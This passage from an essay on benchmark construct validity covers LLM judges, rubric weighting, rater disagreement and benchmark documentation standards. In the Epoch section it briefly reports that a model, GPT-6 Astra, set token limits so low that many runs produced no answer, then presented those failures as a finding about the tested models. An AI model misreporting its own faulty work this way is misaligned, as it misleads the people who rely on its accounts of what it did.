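Agreement on pairs is also much lower than agreement on single questions, although picking among the three options at random would give 33 percent. Errors on single questions accumulate. A pair of replies has about nine scoring questions, and a judge that is right 88 percent of the time, independently on each, gets all nine right in only 0.88⁹ ≈ 32 percent of pairs. But many of these errors don't change which reply wins. The rest of the disagreement may arise because people care about something that no question covers, or consider some questions more important than others. Wen and colleagues could have tested this by adding up the human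 answers to the questions and comparing those totals with the human preferences. If the totals also predicted the preferred reply only 61 percent of the time, a better judge wouldn't help.

The experiment doesn't show that a judge needs to consider the criteria one at a time, either, because the judge that gave a single score used a general grading prompt and never saw ComplexBench's questions. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compare grading item by item with using a single rubric in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND. They suggest considering the item-by-item method for smaller judge models or long lists of criteria, and even then checking that it does better than the single rubric. A capable judge may get most of the benefit from seeing the criteria.

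### Adding one constraint at a time

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was designed to find the point at which a model fails to follow increasingly constrained instructions. It starts with simple requests and adds up to five constraints, one per level. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. Nearly half of the benchmark's 820 instructions are open-ended. For those, an LLM judge sees every stage of the instruction and, unlike ComplexBench's judge, must itself identify the constraints that were added and then decide whether the reply meets each one.

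Jiang and colleagues report two satisfaction rates at each level. The *soft satisfaction rate* is the share of all constraints that the model meets, and the *hard satisfaction rate* is the share of instructions on which it meets every constraint. All 13 models they tested did substantially worse as constraints were added. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did best, but met only about three consecutive constraints on average.

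Errors by the judge can produce some of this decline. Imagine a model that meets every constraint, graded by a judge that recognizes a satisfied constraint 95 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, then

hard satisfaction rate at level *n* = 0.95ⁿ,

which is 95 percent at level 1 and 77 percent at level 5, although the model never made a mistake. The soft rate would stay at 95 percent throughout, so a decline in the soft rate is better evidence that the model itself is struggling. The same caution applies to *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), which uses both measures for programming tasks.

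The levels don't always differ by only one constraint, either. An item that Zhou and Shbita reproduce begins by asking what the economist Milton Friedman believed to be the "sole responsibility" of business. By level 3 the question is about its "primary responsibility", and by level 5 about "the role of a business in society". Friedman's answer to the first question is famous and short, but the last question is open to a broader essay. If a model does worse at level 5, the cause could be the fifth constraint, the four earlier ones or the changed question.

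Zhou and Shbita also consider FollowBench's instructions too simple in structure, since a model can satisfy the added constraints one after another. ComplexBench's conditions are structurally harder, and Wen and colleagues found that such structures are common in practice. Their sample of 300 professional instructions from a Chinese chat service included conditional and nested instructions, which were rare in earlier benchmarks. The ordinary users' instructions they sampled were mostly simpler, so FollowBench may represent everyday requests better than business ones.

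### What equal weights hide

Scoring criteria separately is of little use if the evaluator reports only their average. In Zhou and Shbita's study of sequence diagrams, worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's logic score by almost 13 points, but its overall score, which gave every criterion the same weight, fell. The judges were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B.

Zhou and Shbita list six qualities of a good diagram: valid syntax, adherence to conventions, logic, completeness, correct marking of when each participant is active, and error handling. If all six count equally, the gain of 12.87 points in logic raises the average by only 2.1 points. All scores in the table except those for logic are hypothetical.

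| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 67.71 | 80.58 |
| Completeness | 80.00 | 65.00 |
| Each of the other four | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| Average with equal weights | 74.62 | 74.26 |
| Average with logic counted twice | 73.63 | 75.17 |

The diagrams in this example have become much more logical and much less complete, but the equally weighted average falls only slightly. Counting logic twice turns that small loss into a gain of 1.5 points, so whether the worked examples seem to have helped depends on the weights.

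The separate scores are only as reliable as the judges that assign them. A program can check a diagram's syntax, and Zhou and Shbita recommend leaving that criterion to Mermaid's own parser, but judging the logic requires reading the diagram. In one faulty diagram they print, a login service accepts a user's token, then rejects it as unauthorized in a later branch of the same exchange. Each message is acceptable on its own, so a judge has to follow the whole exchange to notice the contradiction. Zhou and Shbita don't report how often people agreed with the two judges about logic, so the gain of 12.87 points is less certain than its two decimal places make it look.

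### Judges that vary and judges that lean

Zhou and Shbita found that ComplexBench scores varied by up to 2 percent when the same judge graded the same outputs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. That variation is small compared with the gap between a good model and a bad one, but another run of the judge might have changed the order of the three best models in Wen and colleagues' original results, GPT-4 (80.0 percent), Claude 3 Opus (78.8 percent) and GLM-4 (77.9 percent).

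Scores also differed by 2 to 4 percent between the English and Chinese versions of ComplexBench. The judge may not be the cause. Wen and colleagues wrote the instructions in Chinese first, and translation can make a constraint easier or harder. A model may also write better in one language, and that difference is part of the construct for an evaluator who wants to know how well a model follows Chinese instructions.

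Averaging several runs reduces random variation, but not a judge's consistent biases. GPT-4 was both the judge and the top-scoring model on ComplexBench, so even a slight bias toward its own replies could explain its lead of 1.2 points over Claude 3 Opus. A judge from a different developer would be a better check, although models trained on similar text may share biases.

LLM judges have particular difficulty where even experts rely on taste. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports on a study in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent preprints. The 25,139 sets of ratings covered novelty, feasibility, the probability that the idea was true and whether the scientists favored adopting it. LLM judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. Telling the judges to act as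 scientists, or giving them retrieved literature, made little difference. A small model trained on human ratings did up to 27 percent better than the leading models and matched the consistency of human peer reviewers.

Training a judge on expert ratings therefore seems worthwhile, but it teaches the judge to agree with the experts, who may be wrong. The scientists favored ideas that resembled their own and valued probability over novelty. A judge trained on their ratings would presumably reproduce these preferences and give low scores to unfamiliar ideas, even good ones. Social scientists were more tolerant of risky ideas than life scientists were, so a judge trained on the pooled ratings might suit neither group.

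### Rubrics written by experts

The judges in these studies are much more dependable when they are given specific criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies this approach to medical advice. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of 5,000 conversations, with points for what a reply should contain and deductions for harmful or missing advice. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets. On criteria that several physicians had agreed were important, its decisions matched physicians' with an average F1 score of about 0.71. This was similar to the agreement among the physicians themselves, who disagreed fairly often.

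GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, asks models for work products from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. For its main results, professionals from each occupation compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which, rather than scoring it against a list of criteria. Two professionals agreed 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time. An evaluator could therefore use the grader for rough comparisons, but even a perfect grader couldn't agree with the professionals much more often, because they often disagree with each other.

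The research group Epoch AI has graded models by hand on tasks from its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. The models received about the same context as a new employee and had one attempt at each task, without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the rubric items that Epoch applies to human work.

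Epoch would still have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision. A model can meet 65 percent of the items by doing the easy parts, such as suggesting promising research directions, without being able to design a workable experiment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Equal weighting is as misleading here as it was for the diagrams, because a rubric might deduct only one item for a mistake that invalidates the experiment's conclusion.

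Epoch's average also depends on which tasks are included. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. The 65 percent therefore describes tasks that are still difficult for models, and it would have been higher if the chart task had been included. With 11 tasks and one attempt each, a few lucky or unlucky runs could also change a model's average noticeably.

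Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so leading the index was not enough to show that a model could do this work acceptably.

A model used as the grader might prefer its own output to better work by people, which would make the model look closer to replacing an employee than it is. Grading by hand avoids this risk but takes experts' time and would be hard to repeat for every new model.

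### What a list of criteria leaves out

Epoch's rubric uses the standards its staff already apply to each other. Critics can still object that it replaces the construct, good research work, with whatever criteria its writers managed to put down. Someone writing a rubric in advance has the same difficulty as Simon's architect, who discovered most of the requirements for a house while designing it. Few people would think to include "does not mistake a flaw in the setup for a result" before seeing a model do it.

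Rubric writers can avoid such gaps by making the criteria more general. "Interprets the results correctly" would cover GPT-6 Astra's mistake, just as ComplexBench's question about whether a reply is accurate and free of errors covers any false statement about the novels. But applying such a general criterion takes almost as much judgment as grading the whole reply. Narrow criteria are easier to apply consistently but leave more out, so they can make a rubric more reliable while lowering its content validity.

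The objection is strongest for tasks such as fiction or original research, where the merits of a response are hard to anticipate. It is weaker for a discharge letter or a sequence diagram, where experts know most of what can go wrong. It also doesn't automatically make grading without a rubric better, because a grader without one still uses criteria and may apply different ones to each reply without noticing.

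Comparing a rubric with people's verdicts on whole pieces of work can show what the rubric omits. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports such verdicts for the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same project and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. A client can use these figures without agreeing with anyone about the criteria, although they don't show which faults a developer should fix.

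Judging the same work both by rubric and as a whole would test the rubric. If work met every item and was still unacceptable, the rubric would be incomplete, and the reviewers' reasons for rejecting the work could become new items. Epoch's result doesn't show this, because the work its reviewers would reject met only 65 percent of the items. If acceptable work often failed several items, the rubric would contain requirements that don't matter. The people making the overall judgment must not see the rubric scores, or they may simply repeat them.

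### When several ratings are defensible

All these checks compare a judge with human raters, who don't always agree. Evaluators usually treat the majority vote as the correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that many items have no single correct rating, because the item or the criterion is ambiguous or the raters have principled reasons to differ. The paper shows that which judge an evaluator selects, and what they then conclude about the models, can depend on how they collect the human ratings, combine them and measure agreement.

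The sleep prompt shows how this can go wrong. Suppose raters decide whether each of 100 posts is about sleep. Thirty clearly are and 30 clearly aren't. The other 40 are about choosing a mattress, and every rater thinks either answer is reasonable. Since the form allows only one answer, most raters choose yes. Judge A gets all the clear cases right and answers no for the mattress posts. Judge B answers yes for the mattress posts, but also for 10 of the posts that clearly aren't about sleep.

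| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear posts | 60 | 50 |
| Matches the majority on the 40 mattress posts | 0 | 40 |
| Agreement with the majority vote | 60% | 90% |
| Ratings that people consider defensible | 100% | 90% |

An evaluator who relied on the majority vote would choose judge B, the only one that makes real mistakes. The evaluator can avoid this by letting each rater mark every answer they consider defensible, and counting a judge as wrong only when its answer is outside that set. This makes rating slower, and it fails if raters mark everything as defensible to save effort, because then no judge can be wrong. The evaluator can check for this by looking at how often raters select more than one answer, particularly on items that seemed clear to their writer.

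Not all disagreement should be treated this way. Whether a mattress post is about sleep depends on what the user wanted, but whether *Journey to the West* has a character called Monkey is a matter of fact. When two people disagree about a fact in a reply, at least one of them is usually mistaken, so looking it up is better than reporting both opinions. Zhou and Shbita nonetheless describe ComplexBench's question about factual accuracy as very subjective. Some disagreement also comes from tired or careless raters. If the same people rate the same posts again a week later, careless ratings will tend to change while differences of principle persist.

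Rewriting the criterion can remove some of the ambiguity, for example by stating that posts about bedding count. The raters then agree, but only because the rubric's writer has chosen one of the defensible interpretations for them. If users disagree about what the prompt means, the agreement comes from the rubric, and the task itself is still ambiguous.

Reporting the disagreement lets readers see that choice. If one model wrote all 100 posts in the example, a strict reader would count 30 as being about sleep and a lenient one would count 70. Suppose a second model writes 50 posts that are clearly about sleep, 10 about mattresses and 40 about something else. The second model scores higher than the first on the strict reading, 50 to 30, but lower on the lenient one, 60 to 70. More raters or a more consistent judge would not settle which model is better, because that depends on whether the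 person who wrote the prompt would have been happy with a post about mattresses.

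## What benchmark documentation should state

In the example of the posts about sleep, a leaderboard that counted posts about mattresses would show one model at 70 and the other at 60. A reader could not tell from these scores that a stricter interpretation reverses the order. The benchmark's developers decided that mattress posts count, and they could state that decision in the documentation.

### What a reader needs to know

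The other things authors should write down depend on what readers want to claim. Salaudeen and colleagues say that one of the first steps in validating a test is to state the claim explicitly. Suppose a model scored 82 on a benchmark of prompts like the one about sleep, and a company wants to claim on that basis that the model can write its newsletter.

The company first needs the definition of the construct and a list of what it excludes. If the construct is only compliance with length limits, the score is weak evidence about newsletters. The company also needs to know where the prompts came from, because invented prompts may be easier or stranger than its own requests. If a program checked the length of each post and a judge model decided whether the post was about sleep, the company needs to know that too. It can't assess the judge model's decisions without the model's name and the wording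 of its instructions.

The documentation should list the prompt variants tested, because an evaluator may have tried ten wordings and reported the best. It should include a margin of error to show whether a two-point lead over a cheaper model could be due to chance. It should also name the claims that the score doesn't support. Its writers have read the replies and may know, for example, that many passing posts repeat paragraphs, which the company can't work out from the number 82.

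### A checklist for construct validity

Bean and colleagues turned the weaknesses they found in 445 benchmarks into eight recommendations, each with three or four items for authors to check off.

| Recommendation | Checklist items |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise working definition. State the scope and what it excludes. Measure any components separately. |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated tasks. Assess the effect of required formats. Validate any automatic extraction of answers. |
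| Construct a representative dataset | Sample items that represent the whole task. Verify their quality and relevance. Include variations to which models are known to be sensitive. |
| Acknowledge the limitations of reused data | State whether the benchmark adapts an older one. Report the older one's strengths and weaknesses. Compare results on both. Explain how the changes improve validity. |
| Prepare for contamination (test items in training data) | Test for it. Hold back some items. Investigate whether models have probably seen the source material. |
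| Use statistical methods to compare models | Report and justify the sample size. Give uncertainty for every main score. Describe human raters and reduce bias in recruiting and instructing them. Preserve real variation in subjective ratings. |
| Conduct an error analysis | Analyze common failures. Check whether they come from something other than the construct. Discuss any scoring bias this reveals. |
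| Justify construct validity | Explain the relevance to real uses. Connect tasks and metrics to the definition. Compare the benchmark with similar ones. Discuss limitations and trade-offs. |

Some of these items take only a sentence, while others, such as representative sampling, are hard to add once a benchmark exists. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend using the checklist early in the design. They don't expect any benchmark to satisfy every item, but they want authors to publish the completed list as an appendix and explain each item they skipped. Even an unflattering explanation is useful. If the sleep benchmark's documentation states that 300 prompts were too few to hold any back, readers know that developers could have trained on all of them.

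The first two recommendations are the most relevant to ill-defined tasks. When researchers don't agree on a definition, benchmark documentation can at least state what the construct is not. Bean and colleagues give the example that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning. The sleep benchmark's documentation could add that padding a post is not following the instruction. Benchmark developers can also test other abilities separately to keep them out of the score. If a benchmark requires JSON, for instance, they can separately measure how well each model produces JSON, and allow retries so that a formatting slip doesn't count as failing the task.

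Bean and colleagues also applied the checklist to GSM8K, which was released years earlier. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K, used newly written problems and reported results over several runs with standard deviations, but included no error analysis. It noted that arithmetic slips could lower a score meant to reflect reasoning. The model in the paper had a calculator, but the benchmark does not include one, so two published scores can differ because only one evaluator supplied it. Bean and colleagues suggest accepting an expression, such as 17 × 24, as the answer and having the scoring program calculate its value.

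None of the items specifically covers the identity of an LLM judge or the wording of its instructions. This is a serious omission for open-ended tasks, because using a different judge can change the scores.

### Scoping and judge reporting

Zhou and Shbita propose that authors document which aspects of a model's behavior a benchmark measures and explicitly exclude the rest. Their examples are compliance with constraints, semantic adequacy (whether the content is a suitable answer) and structural correctness. For the IFEval item about a story with few i's, the entry could read "measures how often the letter appears; excludes everything else in the prompt". Readers would then be less likely to interpret a pass as evidence that the model followed the whole instruction.

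They also want authors to write a separate rule-based check for each type of constraint where possible, and to document which constraints the rules settle and which they leave to a judge. For the judge, they would have authors report

- how often different judges agree,
- the exact prompt template,
- the version of the judge model and its settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random its output is) and the random seed, and
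- confidence intervals for the final scores.

If a benchmark uses language models as judges, its documentation should state each model's version and prompt so that others can repeat the grading. Agreement between judges is evidence only of reliability, so authors also need to compare the judges' grades with grades given by people.

Zhou and Shbita's own paper appears to omit some of the proposed documentation. It names the two models that judged its sequence diagrams, but gives neither the judges' agreement nor confidence intervals for the logic scores. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the reported gain of almost 13 points might be noise.

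### Existing formats and official guidance

Benchmark developers can start from existing templates. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which document the data used to train or test models. Datasheets don't cover a benchmark's scoring method, so *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a template with fields for a benchmark's goal, intended audience, data, metrics and formulas, along with guidance on interpreting the scores. Two further fields cover known limitations and "out-of-scope uses", which include interpretations that misrepresent the benchmark.

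A field for out-of-scope uses can be useful in principle but filled in poorly. The example card for BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, lists "Deploying models without addressing biases" as an out-of-scope use. This is sensible advice about models, but it doesn't explain how someone might misread a BBQ score. A more useful entry would warn that a good score isn't evidence that a model is free of bias in tasks other than answering questions.

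Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) graded existing benchmarks in *BetterBench*, using 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. Some of the criteria closely match what the newsletter company needs, including a definition of the tested concept, an explanation of how it translates into the task, and a description of how people should and shouldn't use the score. Authors should also report what random guessing would score, which for an instruction-following benchmark could be the score of a fixed reply such as "AAA". BetterBench now has a public database that the team updates with new assessments.

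The table compares these two formats with the checklist and with Zhou and Shbita's proposals. "Partly" means that an author could put the information under a broader heading but might leave it out.

| Information | Bean checklist | Zhou–Shbita proposals | BenchmarkCards | BetterBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the construct | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| What it excludes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
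| How authors sampled the items | yes | no | partly | partly |
| Which criteria rules or judges settle | no | yes | partly | partly |
| Judge's model and prompt | no | yes | partly | partly |
| Effect of different prompts | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Uncertainty | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Claims the score doesn't support | partly | partly | yes | yes |

No column is complete, but a benchmark author could cover everything by filling in a BenchmarkCard and adding a margin of error, a note on prompt variants, and Zhou and Shbita's entries on judges.

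Official guidance is newer and mostly provisional. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on running automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. A companion report on uncertainty, NIST AI 800-3, applies statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate how accurate the language models would be on the wider set of questions that the test items represent. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a further draft from August, NIST AI 200-2, meant to help organizations design their own evaluations. NIST still considers it an open research question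 how to judge a benchmark's validity from public information and how much results depend on the choice of prompt.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published more detailed advice in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. The network says they should document what each benchmark claims to measure and how accurate that claim is, reading the test items themselves where possible. They should also record whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about. The network says evaluators must justify automatic grading, because it can push them toward measuring whatever a machine can score. Those who use a judge model should keep its logs and check its grades against human grades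 on a representative sample.

The network also wants evaluators to record every change they make to a prompt, why they made it and how it affected the results. They should adjust prompts using one part of the benchmark and report the score on another, typically 20 to 30 percent of the items, so that they can't choose wording that happens to suit the final test.

Several of the network's items on defining and justifying a construct repeat Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word. The overlap shows that governments have adopted the checklist, but it isn't independent evidence that these are the right items. The network's scope also excludes interpreting results, which is the step at which the newsletter company would go wrong.

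### A task page that states its limits

MERA, a collection of Russian-language benchmarks, includes an instruction-following test whose documentation states much of this information. Chervyakov's *IFHardBench* describes 1,260 simple writing tasks, each with three to six requirements that a program can check. One task asks what the writer does for pleasure. The reply must have four paragraphs of three sentences each and exactly 492 characters, and must not contain the Russian letter "п". The last word of the first paragraph must also appear in the last paragraph.

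Chervyakov states that the test scores only compliance, "never the meaning of the answer and never knowledge", and doesn't measure writing quality or reasoning. Chervyakov also identifies the intended readers as engineers who need a model's output to meet fixed rules, and says the test shouldn't be used on models that haven't learned to follow instructions.

The sample answer for the free-time task shows why these exclusions matter. A program assembled it from prewritten sentences to prove that the task's five requirements are compatible. The answer meets all five, but its last paragraph jumps from calling an evening's work the best time of day to a journey that took exactly twenty minutes, and then to the writer being online less and less. An editor would reject it, but a reader who has seen the exclusions will understand why it passes.

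The page also covers undeserved points. Chervyakov checked 162 replies written without any requirements and kept only the types of requirement that at most 15 percent of those replies met by accident. Every task also specifies how much text the reply must contain, so a reply like "AAA" can't pass. Some requirements apply only under a condition, such as the background text mentioning rain. When the condition is false, a model can pass without having read the requirement, which Chervyakov lists as a limitation.

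The headline score is the share of replies that meet every requirement. Chervyakov points out that a model with an 80 percent chance of meeting each requirement would meet all five in a set only 33 percent of the time, so readers shouldn't take a score of 33 to mean that the model ignores most of what people ask.

Some of the page's claims still go too far. It lists "self-verification" among the skills it evaluates, on the grounds that a model can't hit an exact character count without checking its own text. The program examines only the finished reply, so its results can't show whether the model checked anything. Chervyakov also argues that the sample answers make any failure the model's fault. Those answers prove that a passing reply exists, but not that each requirement is clearly worded. The page does disclose that people have yet to review a sample of the questions, so readers can at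 least discount that argument.

### A specimen statement for IFEval

Zhou and colleagues describe IFEval's constraints and programs clearly, and warn that very few instructions are completely verifiable. But their paper never states that IFEval doesn't score the quality of the reply. A statement for people who see only the score could read as follows.

> IFEval measures how often a model's replies meet constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, but not whether a reply carries out the rest of the prompt or is accurate, relevant or well written. Its 541 prompts combine simple requests with 25 types of constraint, which were chosen as easy to verify or common in real use. The prompts are not a sample of what users ask for. Programs check every constraint, without an LLM judge. Each prompt has one wording, so the score does not show how a model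 would respond to other wordings. Reports should specify whether a score counts prompts or single instructions, and whether the checks were strict or loose. A strict prompt-level score of 95 percent has a margin of error of about 2 points, and a model that always replies "AAA" scores about 18 percent. Eleven of the original prompts contain errors that can make a compliant reply fail. Many developers train models on the same types of constraint, so a high score may not carry over to other types. The score supports claims about compliance with these constraints, but not the claim that a model follows instructions in general, or that a model scoring 95 percent will fail only 5 percent of users' requests.

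The margin of error comes from the usual formula for a proportion *p* measured on *n* items:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 95 percent on 541 prompts, the margin of error is 1.8 points either way. This treats the prompts as independent random draws from a larger set of similar prompts, and doesn't cover errors in the programs or the effect of rewording. For GPT-4's original score, given in the paper as 76.89 percent, the margin would be 3.6 points, so the decimals mean little. If an evaluator tuned the prompts first and kept a quarter of them for the final score, only 135 would be left. The margin for a score of 95 percent would then double to 3.7 points, enough to hide most differences between leading models.

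The statement is about as long as a paper's abstract. The exclusions belong in its first paragraph because most leaderboards would have room for only that paragraph.

### How often authors provide this information

Benchmark authors often leave out the parts of documentation that take the most work. Bean and colleagues found an argument for the benchmark's validity in about half of the articles they reviewed, and a report of uncertainty in far fewer. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks in BetterBench, Reuel and colleagues found neither repeated runs of the same model nor any report of statistical significance or uncertainty. Seventeen had no convenient script for reproducing their first results, and four had a script for only some of those results. Written documentation was better, averaging 10.1 points out of 15, just above the 10 that the researchers consider reasonably good.

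Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured how much of a standard 28-field record they could fill in from public sources. The median was three fields, or 10.7 percent.

That figure probably understates how much authors document. Much of the information about goals, data and limitations came from automatically generated benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark almost certainly lacked a card, however thorough its paper was. One of the fields that were always empty records whether a benchmark is still maintained, but this field is new and relies on developers to volunteer the information. The 10.7 percent is a better measure of what a reader can find in one standard place than of what authors have documented anywhere.

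In the same collection, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the maximum length of the reply. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the collection doesn't cover.

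When documentation omits the evaluation settings, readers can't tell why reported scores conflict. In 94 of 181 cases where several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold. Different prompts, chance or a mistake could each explain such a gap.

### Whether documentation changes how people use scores

There is much less evidence on use. Sokol and colleagues interviewed researchers and practitioners, showed them example cards, and asked benchmark authors to check cards for their own work. They report that the cards made similar benchmarks easier to tell apart and that the benchmark authors viewed them favorably. In 12 interviews about Evaluation Cards, most of the feedback was also positive, and one policy specialist called the time saved "huge". Both studies measured people's opinions of the cards, not the claims they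 later made about a model.

Anthropic's use of GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, is less encouraging. GPQA scored 11.0 in BetterBench, while MMLU had the lowest score of all, 5.5. Yet when Anthropic introduced Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported results on both without mentioning their limitations or the difference in quality. GPQA's better documentation evidently didn't lead Anthropic to qualify its results. This is a single announcement, and practice may have improved since.

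Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that shows some readers an IFEval score alone and others the same score with the specimen statement, then asks both groups which claims about the model the score supports. If both groups endorsed "follows instructions in general" equally often, the statement would have failed, even if it was complete.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics can object that documentation doesn't repair an invalid test. If a benchmark scores posts by word count and ranks a model that repeats paragraphs above one that writes proper posts, publishing the definition, the code and the margin of error won't change that ranking. A long list of completed fields may even make the test look more trustworthy. BetterBench is open to this criticism because it leaves experts in each subject to assess construct validity, so a poor measure can score well if it is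 thoroughly documented. Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that benchmark authors could raise their scores by concentrating on the easy criteria.

A test is valid or invalid only for a particular claim. Once the author states that the program only counts words, the same result supports the narrower claim that the first model reaches the minimum length more often. That claim is true, and making it requires no change to the test.

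This is a good reason to require disclosure, but disclosure doesn't supply evidence for the broader claim. The newsletter company would learn that the score of 82 is no use to it, which is better than being misled, but it would still have no evidence about newsletters. When faults are easy to fix, fixing them is also better than only disclosing them. Correcting IFEval's 11 faulty prompts helps everyone who uses the benchmark, including people who would never read a note about them.

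Authors also can't disclose faults they don't know about. The BBQ card states that the benchmark covers only certain kinds of bias and only US English. It doesn't mention that scores follow general reasoning more closely than safety, which Ai2 reported about two years after Sokol and colleagues introduced the cards. Filling in a template would not have revealed this, because finding it required analyzing many models' answers. Documentation therefore needs updating as other researchers study a benchmark, but most published papers never change.

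Some rules already require evaluators to do more than disclose a test's weaknesses. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility.

For scores that no such rule covers, the most effective disclosure may be the score's name, because people copy the name and number into announcements and tables without the documentation. Readers who see "Instruction following: 95.9 percent" may take it as a measure of instruction following in general. Naming the same score "prompts with all checkable constraints met" would show them its main limitation.
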